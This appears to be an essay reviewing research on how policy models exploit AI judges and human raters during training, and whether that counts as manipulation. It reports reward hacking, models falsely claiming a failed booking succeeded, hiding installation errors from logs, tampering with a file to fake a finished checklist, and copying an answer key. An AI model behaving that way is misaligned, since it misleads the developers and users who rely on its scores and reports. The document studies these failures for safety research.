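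The instructions told every judge to ignore length, but all five judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, marked padded answers down, often rejecting the better answer because of its padding. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older judge, rewarded padding. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems*, similarly found that strong judges generally gave an answer a lower score after a biasing feature was added to it. Padding an answer is therefore no longer a reliable way to raise its rating, though newer judges may still favour the longer of two natural summaries.

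Neither of these experiments included human raters. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, gave people and models the same pairs of answers. A language model rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery of the user or vagueness. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the experimenters compared the majority's choice with those of four reward models and three AI judges. Across all features, the models disagreed with the human majority 39.4 per cent of the time.

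How often models and people disagreed depended on the feature. Models chose the version with a list 89.5 per cent of the time, but people liked lists too, so the reward models disagreed with them in only about 15 per cent of cases. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed more than half the time. The AI judges chose flattering answers in 75 to 85 per cent of cases, while people chose them about half the time.

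Some of these biases may have started as weak human preferences. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of the human choices used to train the reward models. When only one of two answers contained a list, people chose it 65.5 per cent of the time. When only one contained jargon, they chose it 54.4 per cent of the time. Perhaps people liked lists, or perhaps the answers with lists were better for other reasons. Either way, a reward model can learn to treat lists as a sign of quality and give them far more weight than people do.

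A large difference between people and models can also come partly from noise in the human ratings. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, asked 151 people and three AI judges to rate how verbose various models were, not how good. The AI judges' ratings correlated with word count at 0.87 and the people's at 0.44, which suggests that the judges were mostly counting words. But the human ratings had a reliability of only 0.31, so their correlation with any other measure could hardly exceed $\sqrt{0.31}$, or about 0.56. Correcting for this raises the human figure to about 0.79, close to the judges' 0.87.

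### Order

The order in which a judge reads two answers doesn't affect which is better, but it strongly influenced older AI judges. When Lukassen and colleagues swapped the answers, two judges from 2024 changed 37 and 21 more verdicts per hundred than when they judged the answers again in the same order. For each of the five judges from 2026, the increase was at most six per hundred.

Order bias returned in a newer kind of judge, the typed decision model. These models give a probability for each permitted verdict without writing any text, which makes them much cheaper than ordinary AI judges. Lukassen and colleagues tested eight and found the bias in all of them, with effects of up to 24 verdicts per hundred. Two of the eight were built on Qwen3.8-27B, which had no such bias as an ordinary judge. The experiment can't show whether the extra training, the lack of a written explanation or something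 else brought the bias back.

The order of options also affects people, who sometimes choose the first one on a list, but it can affect AI judges much more strongly. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed a set of runs with older models in which one model chose the first text 92 per cent of the time and another chose the second about nine times in ten.

### Claimed authority and authorship

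People and models have each turned out to be the more gullible about labels, in two experiments that gave both the same texts.

Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a book that retells one anecdote in 99 styles. They had GPT-4 write its own version in 30 of those styles. Then 556 people and 13 models chose which of two passages matched the style better. With correct labels, people chose GPT-4's passage 47.8 per cent of the time. With the labels swapped, so that GPT-4's passage appeared to be by Queneau, they chose it 61.5 per cent of the time, a shift of 13.7 points. The models shifted from 29.8 to 64.1 per cent, or 34.3 points. Without labels, they had chosen about equally. The result did not depend on Queneau's fame, since the models showed a similar bias when the labels said only "AI-authored" and "Human-authored".

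Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic?*, found the opposite ordering. They asked 505 people and three models to rate the logic of comments on news stories. Half the comments contained a fallacy. People rated the fallacious comments 2.40 out of 5 on average when they had no label, and 3.35 when they were labeled as human-written. Labels made little difference to how people rated sound comments. The models' ratings of both kinds of comment stayed largely the same regardless of the label.

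The difference between the tasks probably explains much of this. A fallacy is in the text, so a model that can find it doesn't need to know who wrote the comment. Nothing in a passage settles whether it captures a style, so judges may rely on the label. The literary experiment also showed the two labels side by side, which draws attention to them, while each person in the fallacy experiment saw only one label throughout. The two studies used different models, too. It would be premature to say that either people or models generally defer more to labels.

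Models seem more likely to defer when they are less sure. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026), models answered questions that invite common misconceptions, with or without first seeing other models' answers. Their average score for endorsing falsehoods was 0.142 when they saw no other answers, 0.255 when all the answers they saw were wrong, and 0.397 when those wrong answers also carried authority labels. The labels made almost no difference when the other answers were correct or mixed, so they mattered only when the models saw nothing that contradicted the wrong answers. This resembles how people defer to experts who all agree.

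The effect of citations has varied between experiments. Lukassen and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which fake references and rich formatting swayed both people and models. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) reported that adding five to seven genuine references to an answer did not sway GPT-4o-mini. In Lukassen and colleagues' own tests, invented citations counted against an answer. The accuracy of a typical typed decision model rose from 66 to 81 per cent when the citation was in the worse answer and fell to 41 per cent when it was in the better one. The 2026 AI judges reacted similarly to citations in better answers.

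Many tests of judges add the suspicious feature, such as an invented citation, only to the worse answer. A judge that penalizes citations then looks robust, or even good at spotting weak answers, although it is responding to the citation and not to the answer. But some of the invented citations were implausible, so penalizing them may have been reasonable. A test with real citations would show which explanation is right.

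### Tone and familiar prose

Human manipulators often use confidence and emotion. People often approve of flawed answers that sound assertive, and Nahar and colleagues cite research in which emotional framing made people worse at noticing fallacies. AI judges don't always react the same way. When Lukassen and colleagues rewrote better answers in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone, the accuracy of a typical typed decision model fell from 99 to 42 per cent. The 2026 AI judges were also biased against emotional answers.

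The rewriting may have changed more than the tone. Some of the rewritten answers changed almost every judge's verdict and others changed almost none, which suggests that a few of them had become less clear. Finding out would require showing the same answers to people.

People can also be suspicious of polish. In *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (2025), people and models sorted real product reviews from fake ones. People spotted fakes more easily when the review gave a higher rating, perhaps because they distrust overenthusiastic praise. Some models, such as Grok-3, tended to call every review real. People and models agreed little about the fakes and seem to have used different cues.

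The largest difference between people and models concerns prose that a model has written. Laurito and colleagues (2025) had five models choose between two descriptions of the same product, one by a person and one by a model. The models chose GPT-4's descriptions 77 to 95 per cent of the time, and people chose them 36 per cent of the time. This might be because each model recognises and favours its own writing. Żatuchin tested that explanation by splitting the share of choices that judge $j$ gives to writer $i$ into parts:

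$$y_{ij} = \mu + a_i + b_j + \gamma\,[i=j] + e_{ij}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall level, $a_i$ is how attractive the writer's text is to every judge, $b_j$ is how much the judge favours model-written text in general, and $e_{ij}$ is noise. The term $\gamma$ applies only where judge and writer are the same model. Across products, paper abstracts and film summaries, the estimate of $\gamma$ was 0.019, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.008 to 0.046. The models therefore all favour model-written text, but any extra preference for their own text is too small to detect.

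The nearest human counterpart is a liking for the familiar, and Żatuchin cites evidence that AI judges favour text they find predictable, whoever wrote it. People's preferences seem to vary with the kind of text. In *AI-AI Bias* (2024), the preprint of the experiment, people chose GPT-4's product descriptions only 28 per cent of the time but its paper abstracts 60 per cent. The published human figures differ somewhat.

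### Wrong arguments that look right

When an answer misleads an AI judge by its argument, the obvious human counterpart is sophistry. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) found that people and preference models both sometimes chose a convincingly written answer that agreed with the user's mistake over a correct one. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) points out that the human part of that study used a model explicitly instructed to deceive. That part showed that people can be misled in this way, but not that ordinary training would produce such answers.

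People and models don't fall for exactly the same arguments. In the fallacy experiment, people were more accepting of hasty generalisations and false dilemmas, while the models were more accepting of appeals to nature and tradition.

The wrong answers that spread in Wang's training runs were also mostly arguments. Of 220 answers that had fooled a judge, 127 set the problem up wrongly, 54 contained an arithmetic slip and 28 misread a quantity. Almost all were fluent and confident. Under one judge, the wrong answers that fooled it were shorter on average than those that didn't (124 tokens against 146). A human marker in a hurry could easily miss the same mistakes. Zhou found that such errors also get past unrelated judges, which suggests that their success doesn't depend on one model's quirks.

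### Changes to the record

An evaluator who reasons perfectly can still reach a wrong verdict if the record they rely on is misleading. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early example in which human evaluators watched videos of a simulated robot hand and were supposed to reward it for grasping a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball but seemed to be holding it from the evaluators' viewpoint, so they rewarded it. In another case, a language model modified a file without its simulated evaluator's knowledge, which made an unfinished checklist look complete.

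People are misled in the same ways, for example by forged receipts and doctored accounts. Kenton and colleagues' policy model wrote commentary in the judge's voice, much as a pupil might add the examiner's ticks to their own exam script. People do have the advantage that they can become suspicious and ask to see the hand from another angle, while an AI judge that receives one prompt and returns one verdict has no such opportunity. This difference comes from how developers set up the judge, and a person who saw only the same prompt would be no better off.

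### Training against a reward model

A bias matters more once a model trains against it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how this happens with reward models. They used a large reward model in place of human raters, trained smaller reward models to imitate it, and then trained policy models to please the smaller ones. The large model's score showed whether the policy was really improving. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far training has moved the policy's outputs from where they began, then in reinforcement learning the large model's score followed

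$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants that depend on the smaller reward model. The score rises at first, peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, and then falls, even though the smaller model's own score keeps improving. Larger reward models held up better. The size of the policy model seemed to matter little, since a policy with 6 billion parameters overoptimised about as much as one with 1.2 billion.

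Later work has mostly agreed that the evaluator is important. Wang cites an experiment by Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2025), who varied the sizes of both models in a creative writing task and found that the reward model's size mattered most.

### Training against an AI judge

Wang tested the same question on AI judges, using 12 pairings of two small policy models (0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters) with eight judges. The policy models trained on grade-school mathematics problems, and the judges saw no reference answers. Average accuracy on new problems never rose by more than 4 percentage points in any pairing during training. But the judge accepted more of the policy model's answers in all 11 pairings where Wang recorded acceptance rates. One 3-billion-parameter judge went from accepting 57 per cent of the smaller policy model's answers to accepting 91 per cent, while that model's accuracy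 fell from 33 to 25 per cent.

This differs from the curve that Gao, Schulman and Hilton found, in which real performance improves at first. Wang also ran a control that rewarded correct answers directly. The larger policy model gained 0.054 in that control, so its failure to improve under the judges was probably due to them. The smaller one gained only 0.022, which could be chance, so it might not have learned much under any reward.

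Wang measured a judge's quality by its AUC before training, which is the probability that it scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one. To compare judges that started with different false-positive rates, Wang calculated what share of the remaining room for error each policy model had used up:

$$h = \frac{F - F_0}{1 - F_0}$$

Here $F_0$ is the false-positive rate before training and $F$ is the rate later. The table shows the results for the smaller policy model.

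| Judge | AUC before training | False-positive rate before | Rate in steps 101–150 | Share of room used up ($h$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.885 | 0.16 | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.844 | 0.27 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.842 | 0.28 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.829 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.762 | 0.45 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.759 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
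| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.740 | 0.45 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

Across all 12 pairings, the correlation between AUC and $h$ was −0.69, so better judges tended to be exploited less deeply. Even the best judge eventually accepted about half of the wrong answers. Size alone was a poor predictor, since the three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters ranged from 0.37 to 0.85.

One might expect a judge to last longer the further its ability exceeds the policy model's. Wang defined this gap as the log-odds of the judge's AUC minus the log-odds of the policy model's accuracy. For the smaller policy and the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, it was

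$$\log\frac{0.844}{0.156} - \log\frac{0.33}{0.67} \approx 2.40$$

For the larger policy and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge, it was only 1.49. The first judge should therefore have lasted at least as long as the second, but $h$ reached 0.3 after about 17 steps with the first and about 45 with the second. Another comparison of two policy-judge pairings also contradicted the prediction.

This is evidence against the gap explaining the pace, but 12 pairings are too few to separate the gap's effect from that of the judge's quality. Only one judge was smaller than its policy model, and it could solve about as many of the problems as the policy model could. Wang's results therefore provide little evidence about the case that most worries Kenton and colleagues, where the policy model is much more capable than its judge.

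### Training that misleads human raters

Wen and colleagues tested whether the answers that such training produces mislead people. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a policy model usually trains against an automatic stand-in for human raters. In one task, the model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, with a reward model as the stand-in. In the other, it wrote programs and was rewarded when they passed two simple tests, because a pilot study had shown that human raters mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

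Thirty-five raters then judged answers to questions about a passage, with three minutes for each question, and ten students judged programs, with ten minutes for each. Both groups saw answers from before and after training. They approved more of the answers from after training, but those answers were hardly more often correct. On questions, the raters' false-positive rate rose from 46.7 to 70.2 per cent when the reward model was trained on other people's general preferences, and from 41.0 to 65.1 per cent when it imitated ratings of this particular task. On programs, the false-positive rate rose by 18.3 percentage points.

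The trained models learned to select or invent supporting evidence, and to make arguments that were consistent but untrue or that contained subtle causal errors. Their wrong programs were harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes people usually check for. These are mostly arguments that look right, though nobody had told the models to mislead anyone.

As in Zhou's experiment, training made wrong answers more likely to be accepted without making the model more accurate. The human raters, like Zhou's judge, may also have had ability they did not use. People without a time limit had worked out the correct answers to the passage questions, but the raters had only three minutes. That is not enough to read a passage of about 5,000 tokens carefully, so they had to rely largely on the argument they were shown. A judge limited to a short reply is in a similar position.

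What misleads an AI judge doesn't always mislead people. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) trained a model to predict the next line of an everyday conversation. An AI judge compared each attempt with what the person had said and scored it for similar meaning and completeness. The scores rose throughout training, but the model's replies became long-winded and full of needless affirmation. Two people compared 100 of the replies with the real ones, without knowing which was which. They never preferred a reply from a judge-trained model, although they preferred the untrained model's reply 36.5 per cent of the time.

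Wen and colleagues asked raters whether an answer was correct, which took work to decide, while Gandhi and colleagues asked annotators which reply sounded natural, which people can judge at a glance. The AI judge in the second study was also scoring something slightly different from naturalness. Training against a machine seems most likely to mislead people when the machine imitates their judgement and when they can't easily check the answer themselves.

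### Training for the approval of simulated users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) is often relevant to discussions of models that manipulate people, but its users were simulated. One language model chatted with users and was trained on their approval, while other language models played the users and decided whether to approve. The study is therefore better evidence about training against AI judges than about how people respond.

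In one setting, the model had to book something for the user, but the booking tool failed. The user couldn't see this and tended to disapprove when the model admitted the error, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another, users asked a therapy chatbot about harmful things they wanted to do, such as taking drugs. When some users approved of encouragement and others of good advice, the model learned to use descriptions of their character to tell them apart. Even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, it encouraged those users and behaved normally with the rest.

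The experimenters made this possible by writing the vulnerable users to be gullible or dependent on the chatbot. They argue that some real users probably give similar feedback, which is plausible, but the experiment doesn't show how many do. The failed booking doesn't rely on that assumption, since no user could see what the tool had done.

The researchers also had an AI judge remove problematic conversations from the training data. *Targeted Manipulation & Deception* (Carroll, 2024), a talk about the study, describes a user who wanted tickets for an international film festival. The model said that reading subtitles for several films could be tiring and suggested trying a shorter film first, instead of lying about the booking. The judge was less likely to object to this than to a lie. Training had replaced a false statement about the booking with a poor but presentable argument, which a human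 reader might also have let through.

### What the differences mean for the definitions

Wrong arguments that look right and changes to the record mislead both people and machines, so the human definitions fit them best. Suppose that a policy model invents a quotation, and both a human rater and an AI judge accept its answer because of it. The text and the model that wrote it are the same in both cases, so someone who thinks that only the rater was manipulated must point to a difference between the rater and the judge. On a trickery account, the difference would be that the rater has beliefs and the judge doesn't. On an account that requires only a failure to track reasons, there may be no difference. Changes to the record are like the case of Rudinow's malingerer, and whether they count as manipulation depends on whether manipulating the situation does.

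Surface features also affect both AI judges and people, but often to different degrees and sometimes in opposite directions. Gorin's fourth condition fits these cases because it depends only on whether a means of influence reliably tracks reasons, not on whether people would respond to it. Defining manipulation as trickery fits less well, because a list or a calm tone need not cause a false belief about anything in the answer. A model can also exploit a judge's biases against certain features, which is easy to overlook. For example, a model trained against a judge that is biased against citations could win approval by leaving out a good one. This could be manipulation under Gorin's condition, even though the answer is correct and contains nothing misleading.

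None of these exploits clearly works by pressure. The judges marked emotional answers down, so little here resembles a guilt trip or a threat to sulk.

The strict bypassing account fits empty triggers best, and it fits a wrong argument only if the judge fails to consider that argument. A test based on this account will therefore pick out the faults that seem unique to machines, but may exclude the wrong arguments that also mislead people.

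## Deciding who is manipulated: the judge or the people relying on it

A developer who trains a model against an AI judge may never read the model's answers and see only the percentage that the judge accepts. If the judge accepts many wrong answers, the developer forms a false belief about the model and may release it as a result. One could then say that the model manipulated the developer, and that the judge was only the means.

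Researchers and lawmakers have written several definitions of manipulation for AI, nearly all meant for cases where an AI system manipulates a person.

### A definition that allows an AI target

The main exception is *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Ashton and colleagues, 2023), which compares earlier definitions along four axes: incentives, intent, covertness and harm.

A system has an incentive for a behaviour if that behaviour increases its reward in training. One can look for incentives by drawing a causal diagram. If a path runs from the system's actions to its reward through some variable, such as a user's mood, the system can increase its reward by changing that variable. When a policy model trains against an AI judge, the path runs from the model's answer through the judge's verdict to the reward, so the training is designed to give the model an incentive to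 influence the verdict.

A system has intent if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. Only behaviour counts, so even a lookup table (a fixed list of responses) could have intent if its responses matched a good planner's. Covertness depends on how unaware the target is of the specific ways the system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues leave harm out of their definition, partly because some manipulation seems beneficial and partly because people disagree politically about which changes in belief are harmful.

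Under their definition, an AI system manipulates a person "(or other agent)" when it behaves as if it had an incentive to change them, and the attempt is both intentional and covert.

The words in brackets allow an AI target, but Carroll and colleagues don't discuss one, and all their examples have human targets. It isn't obvious that a judge is an agent. When discussing intent, they cite a rough definition of agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently. A judge with fixed weights gets no feedback on the effects of its verdicts, so it would keep giving the same verdicts if those effects changed. A judge trained to give correct verdicts fits this definition better, because different consequences in training would have made it judge differently.

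Covertness is also hard to apply to a judge. We can ask people whether they noticed the influence, though they may say yes just to be agreeable. If we ask a judge, the exploit might affect its answer too. It may be better to warn the judge about the exploit and see whether it still gives the same verdict. Some influences persist after a warning. The judges that Lukassen and colleagues told to ignore length still marked padded answers down, much as people give in to a guilt trip they recognise.

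The phrase "as if" causes a different problem, because for any behaviour one can invent an objective that gives 1 for that behaviour and 0 for everything else. Every system would then count as pursuing some incentive. Carroll and colleagues suggest counting only objectives that describe the behaviour compactly. Under this test, a lookup table that covertly influences people in many settings manipulates them, while one that happens to influence one person in one setting probably doesn't. By the same reasoning, a policy model that once returned an empty answer by chance is not manipulating its judge. If it returns empty answers to most problems, "get the judge's approval" describes its behaviour much more briefly than a list of its outputs. This test agrees with the condition that Pepp and colleagues proposed, but applying it doesn't require knowing how the model was trained.

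An earlier definition, by Kenton and a different group of colleagues (2021), covers only human targets. As Carroll and colleagues describe it, the human's response must benefit the AI system, intent is not required, and one of the factors is whether the influence bypassed the human's rational deliberation. If "judge" replaced "human", any wrong answer the judge accepted would meet the first condition, because the AI system is rewarded for acceptance. The rest of the definition would depend on whether the judge deliberates.

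Machine-learning researchers also use a separate term, "strategic manipulation", for when people change their behaviour to get a better result from an automated system, as academics do when they inflate their citation counts. Carroll and colleagues distinguish this from their own concept, and using the term doesn't imply that a ranking formula has a mind. A policy model that exploits an AI judge by returning a lone punctuation mark seems closer to strategic manipulation than to what Iago does to Othello.

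### Google DeepMind's study of people

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) defines manipulation as a harmful kind of persuasion that influences a person's decisions by deliberately getting around or weakening their capacity to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. The paper distinguishes harm in the process, which occurs even if the attempt fails, from harm in the outcome, which occurs only if the person changes their beliefs or behaviour to their own disadvantage.

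The researchers ran nine studies with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, on public policy, finance and health. Participants first gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, such as how far they supported a policy. About a third then read cards that favoured one side. The others talked to Gemini 3 Pro for at least five exchanges while it argued for one side. In one version, the researchers instructed it to use specific manipulative tactics. In the other, they gave it a hidden goal but told it not to deceive anyone or invent facts. Participants then gave their opinion again and could act on it, for instance by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus.

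In the policy studies, 30.3 per cent of the model's responses contained a manipulative tactic when it was told to use such tactics, and 8.8 per cent did when it wasn't. The two versions did not differ significantly in how often they changed people's views, but both changed them more often than the cards did. In finance, the manipulative version strengthened existing beliefs more often but did not reverse significantly more of them. In health, it reversed more beliefs than either the other version or the cards. Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with fewer changes of mind, and maligning other people with more, but the researchers did not correct for the number of correlations they tested.

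Akbulut and colleagues conclude that how often a model tries to manipulate people does not reliably predict how often it succeeds. This seems right, although their measure of success also includes people who simply heard a good argument. Because the comparison was with one-sided cards, the results also show only how much the conversation added to slanted information, not how much it influenced people overall.

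Their definition excludes AI targets, because under it manipulation succeeds only if a human changes their view. But their two measurements are easy to adapt to AI judges, and Lyu and colleagues' measure of exposure already combines the equivalent two.

Akbulut and colleagues also used an AI judge to count the manipulative tactics. They checked it against more than 5,400 human annotations of 499 responses, and used it only on the policy conversations because they had validated it only there. If a model learned to word its guilt trips so that this judge missed them, the count would be too low, and the obvious victims would be the people who relied on that count.

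### Law and company rules

The European Union's AI Act bans some manipulative AI. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Tomei and Gorman, 2023) quotes the draft that the European Parliament adopted in June 2023. The draft would ban subliminal techniques and "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" that impair a person's ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead that person to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and cause or be likely to cause someone significant harm. The Act passed in 2024 also protects persons, and its ban has applied since February 2025. It still requires significant harm, as Akbulut and colleagues point out.

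An AI judge is not a person, so tricking one does not in itself break this law. The people relying on the judge are persons, though. Suppose a hospital manager buys a diagnostic model because an AI judge wrongly passed it, and patients suffer as a result. The manager has made a decision they would not otherwise have made, and it has caused serious harm. It is still doubtful that the ban would apply, because the model exploited the judge in training, before going on the market, and may have used no technique on the manager.

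Franklin and colleagues propose a fuller legal definition of deception. It would include giving misleading information about a system's capabilities and behaving differently during an evaluation, if this is likely to cause significant harm. Under this definition, a model that inflated its own test results could count as deceiving the people who use them, whether or not the test itself can be deceived.

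According to Akbulut and colleagues, the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models also defines harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes. That definition is difficult to apply to a single false verdict. Krook (2025) similarly worries, in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, that the Act won't prevent chatbots from causing harm that builds up over many conversations, each of which seems insignificant. A single score also matters little in a training run with tens of thousands of them.

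Financial law may be a better model. Carroll and colleagues explain that regulators generally describe market manipulation as behaviour that gives a false impression of supply and demand, and therefore of a price or benchmark. Some jurisdictions require intent, but the UK does not. People who rely on a false price can lose money even though a price has no mind to manipulate and algorithms now do much of the trading. Similarly, people who rely on an AI judge's score can be harmed if the score is false.

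Companies that write rules for their models also have to choose whom those rules protect. Akbulut and colleagues note that several developers now refer to manipulation or related concepts in the documents they publish about their models. A rule against manipulating users would not protect an AI judge in a training run, because the judge is not a user. If the rule instead prohibited misleading the people responsible for the model, it would cover a false score, and no one would have to decide whether the judge itself can be manipulated.

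### The judge as an instrument

A seller who winds back a car's odometer deceives the buyer, not the odometer. Similarly, someone who sees an AI judge as an instrument can say that a model exploiting it deceives the people who rely on the judge. This view avoids the dispute about whether AI judges have beliefs, because the people relying on them certainly do. It also fits the case of the contract-review agent that copied the answer key, since only the people who read the agent's score came away with a false belief.

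The instrument view is less satisfying for wrong arguments that look right, because it leaves out how the exploit works. The judge that accepted 31 as the total of three numbers had read the working, which an odometer doesn't do, and a person in a hurry might have accepted it too.

An exploit can manipulate both the judge and the people relying on it. Suppose a company shows its auditor forged invoices, the auditor signs the accounts, and investors buy shares. The company has deceived both the auditor and the investors, even though the investors never saw the invoices. If the auditor were an AI system, one might doubt that the company had deceived it, but the company would still have deceived the investors. So whether an exploit deceives the people relying on the judge doesn't depend on what kind of judge it is.

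### Deceptive inflation

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, give a formal definition of misleading an evaluator. Their evaluator is a person who sees only part of what happened. Let $G(s)$ be the true value of a sequence of events $s$, and $G_{\text{obs}}(s)$ the value that the evaluator expects it to have, given what they can see. The evaluator's overestimate is

$$E^{+}(s) = \max\left(0,\; G_{\text{obs}}(s) - G(s)\right)$$

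A policy $\pi$ exhibits deceptive inflation relative to a reference policy if the evaluator's average overestimate of it, $\bar{E}^{+}(\pi)$, and the average value the evaluator sees in it, $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$, are both higher than for the reference.

In the paper's example, an assistant installs software and can hide error messages from the log the user reads. When nothing appears in the log, the user doesn't know whether the assistant hid a failed installation or never attempted it. If the user thinks hiding is unlikely, training teaches the assistant to hide its errors.

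Scott Emmons, one of the researchers, compares this to sweeping dirt under the couch as a child when his parents told him to clean the house. He tells Filan in *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons* that the definition deliberately ignores what goes on inside the agent. The agent only needs to have learned by trial and error to do something that gives people worse beliefs and earns it more approval. A robot might open a refrigerator door and a confused owner might conclude that it had cleaned the whole house, but training would not select for opening the door unless doing so earned the robot more approval.

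A worse policy needs help from the evaluator's errors to look best. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, state this precisely. Let $J(\pi)$ be a policy's true average value and $\Delta(\pi) = J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) - J(\pi)$ the evaluator's error. If $\pi^{*}$ is truly the best policy but $\pi'$ looks best, then $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi') \geq J_{\text{obs}}(\pi^{*})$. Substituting $J + \Delta$ on each side gives

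$$\Delta(\pi') - \Delta(\pi^{*}) \geq J(\pi^{*}) - J(\pi')$$

So the evaluator's error must favour the worse policy by at least the true gap between the two policies. The proof uses only the scores, so it applies to AI judges as well as to people.

That error can occur without deception. Lang and colleagues prove that when events fully determine what an evaluator observes, a policy that wrongly looks best must show deceptive inflation, "overjustification", or both. In overjustification, the policy gets the evaluator to underestimate it less, but does the task worse as a result. Emmons's example is a child who keeps carrying a broom past his parents while they are trying to watch television. They learn something true about the cleaning, so he isn't tricking them, but they would rather he didn't keep walking past.

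To apply the definition to a judge of mathematics, one can count a correct answer as worth 1 and an accepted answer as appearing to be worth 1. The average overestimate is then the share of all answers that were wrong but accepted. In Zhou's experiment, the judge came to pass 94 per cent of answers when about 20 per cent were correct, and the average overestimate rose from about half to about three-quarters. The pass rate rose too, so the trained model shows deceptive inflation relative to the untrained one.

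But Lang and colleagues use the truly best policy as their reference. The judge accepted about 96 per cent of correct answers, so a model that was always right would probably have scored slightly higher than the one that was usually wrong. The second condition would then fail, and there would be no deceptive inflation. Emmons told Filan that the researchers had considered letting people choose their own reference, but thought this would let them change the definition's meaning too much. For classifying an exploit, the untrained model still seems the better reference, because comparing against it shows what the training added.

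### From a false verdict to a bad decision

Lang and colleagues' evaluator sees only part of what happened, and so resembles the principal more than the judge. The mathematics judge saw the whole answer, whereas a principal may see only the pass rate.

A careful principal would not take that rate at face value. They might measure the judge's errors before training and use them to correct the score. If $p$ is the pass rate, $F$ the false-positive rate and $N$ the share of correct answers that the judge rejects, the model's accuracy is

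$$a = \frac{p - F}{1 - F - N}$$

With Zhou's error rates from before self-play ($F = 0.651$ and $N = 0.036$), correcting a pass rate of 0.716 gives an accuracy of 0.21, which is right. After self-play, the pass rate is 0.94 and the same correction gives 0.92, though the true accuracy is still about 0.20. The principal used a valid formula and carefully measured error rates, but training has since changed the false-positive rate, and the principal cannot tell this from the score.

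If the principal had decided to release any model with an accuracy above 80 per cent, they would now release this one. They would be acting on a false belief that they had reached by reasoning sensibly from their evidence. This fits the trickery account well. It doesn't fit the strict bypassing account, because the principal weighed reasons, even though those reasons were about a score and not about any answer.

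During training, the principal never hears about most of the judge's individual verdicts. A single exploit therefore affects only the judge and doesn't deceive the principal, whose false belief comes from the verdicts taken together.

### Whether a model can manipulate through a delegate

False beliefs don't always come from manipulation, since a broken thermometer can cause them too. The policy model's reward depends on the judge's verdict and not on the principal's beliefs, so the model would earn the same reward if the principal never looked at the score. Under Carroll and colleagues' account of incentives, misleading the principal is then a side effect. Even a model that reasons about its grader may not consider who reads the grader's scores.

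This changes if people use the scores to decide which models to keep. Suppose a developer trains ten versions of a model and continues with the one that scores highest. That version survives because the developer believes it is the best. If it won because it exploited the judge most, its behaviour persists partly because it misled a person. On an account like that of Pepp and colleagues, with trickery in place of bypassing, the model has manipulated the developer, even if the developer never read any of its answers.

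People who delegate their judgement don't accept every consequence of doing so. An employer who lets an assistant screen job applications has accepted only that the assistant will sometimes make mistakes. An applicant who lies to the assistant still deceives the employer. Rudinow's malingerer also used a go-between to manipulate his psychiatrist, who, unlike the principal, at least knew what was happening.

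A model can manipulate a principal who never reads its output if the model's effect on the principal helps to explain the model's behaviour. Otherwise, the model has only misled them. This distinction matters more for predicting what happens next than for deciding whether to trust a score, because a developer who keeps selecting models by the same score will keep selecting for whatever inflates it.

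### Why it would be wrong

Researchers already treat human and AI targets differently. Akbulut and colleagues had an ethics committee supervise their study, used invented funds and food supplements, and debriefed participants afterwards. Carroll and colleagues note that manipulation experiments raise fewer ethical problems when the subjects are not human. Experimenters routinely let models trick AI judges thousands of times, and nobody debriefs the judges. The usual explanations of why manipulation is wrong mostly support this practice, though it could be mistaken.

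The simplest explanation of why manipulation is wrong is that it harms someone. A judge without welfare can't be harmed, but the principal and the public can. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that harm can't be the whole explanation in the human case, because manipulating people for their own good also seems at least somewhat wrong. It is hard to find a similar wrong, separate from harm, in manipulating a judge. If a model tricks a judge in an experiment and the researchers then delete everything, nobody has lost anything and there seems to be nothing to regret.

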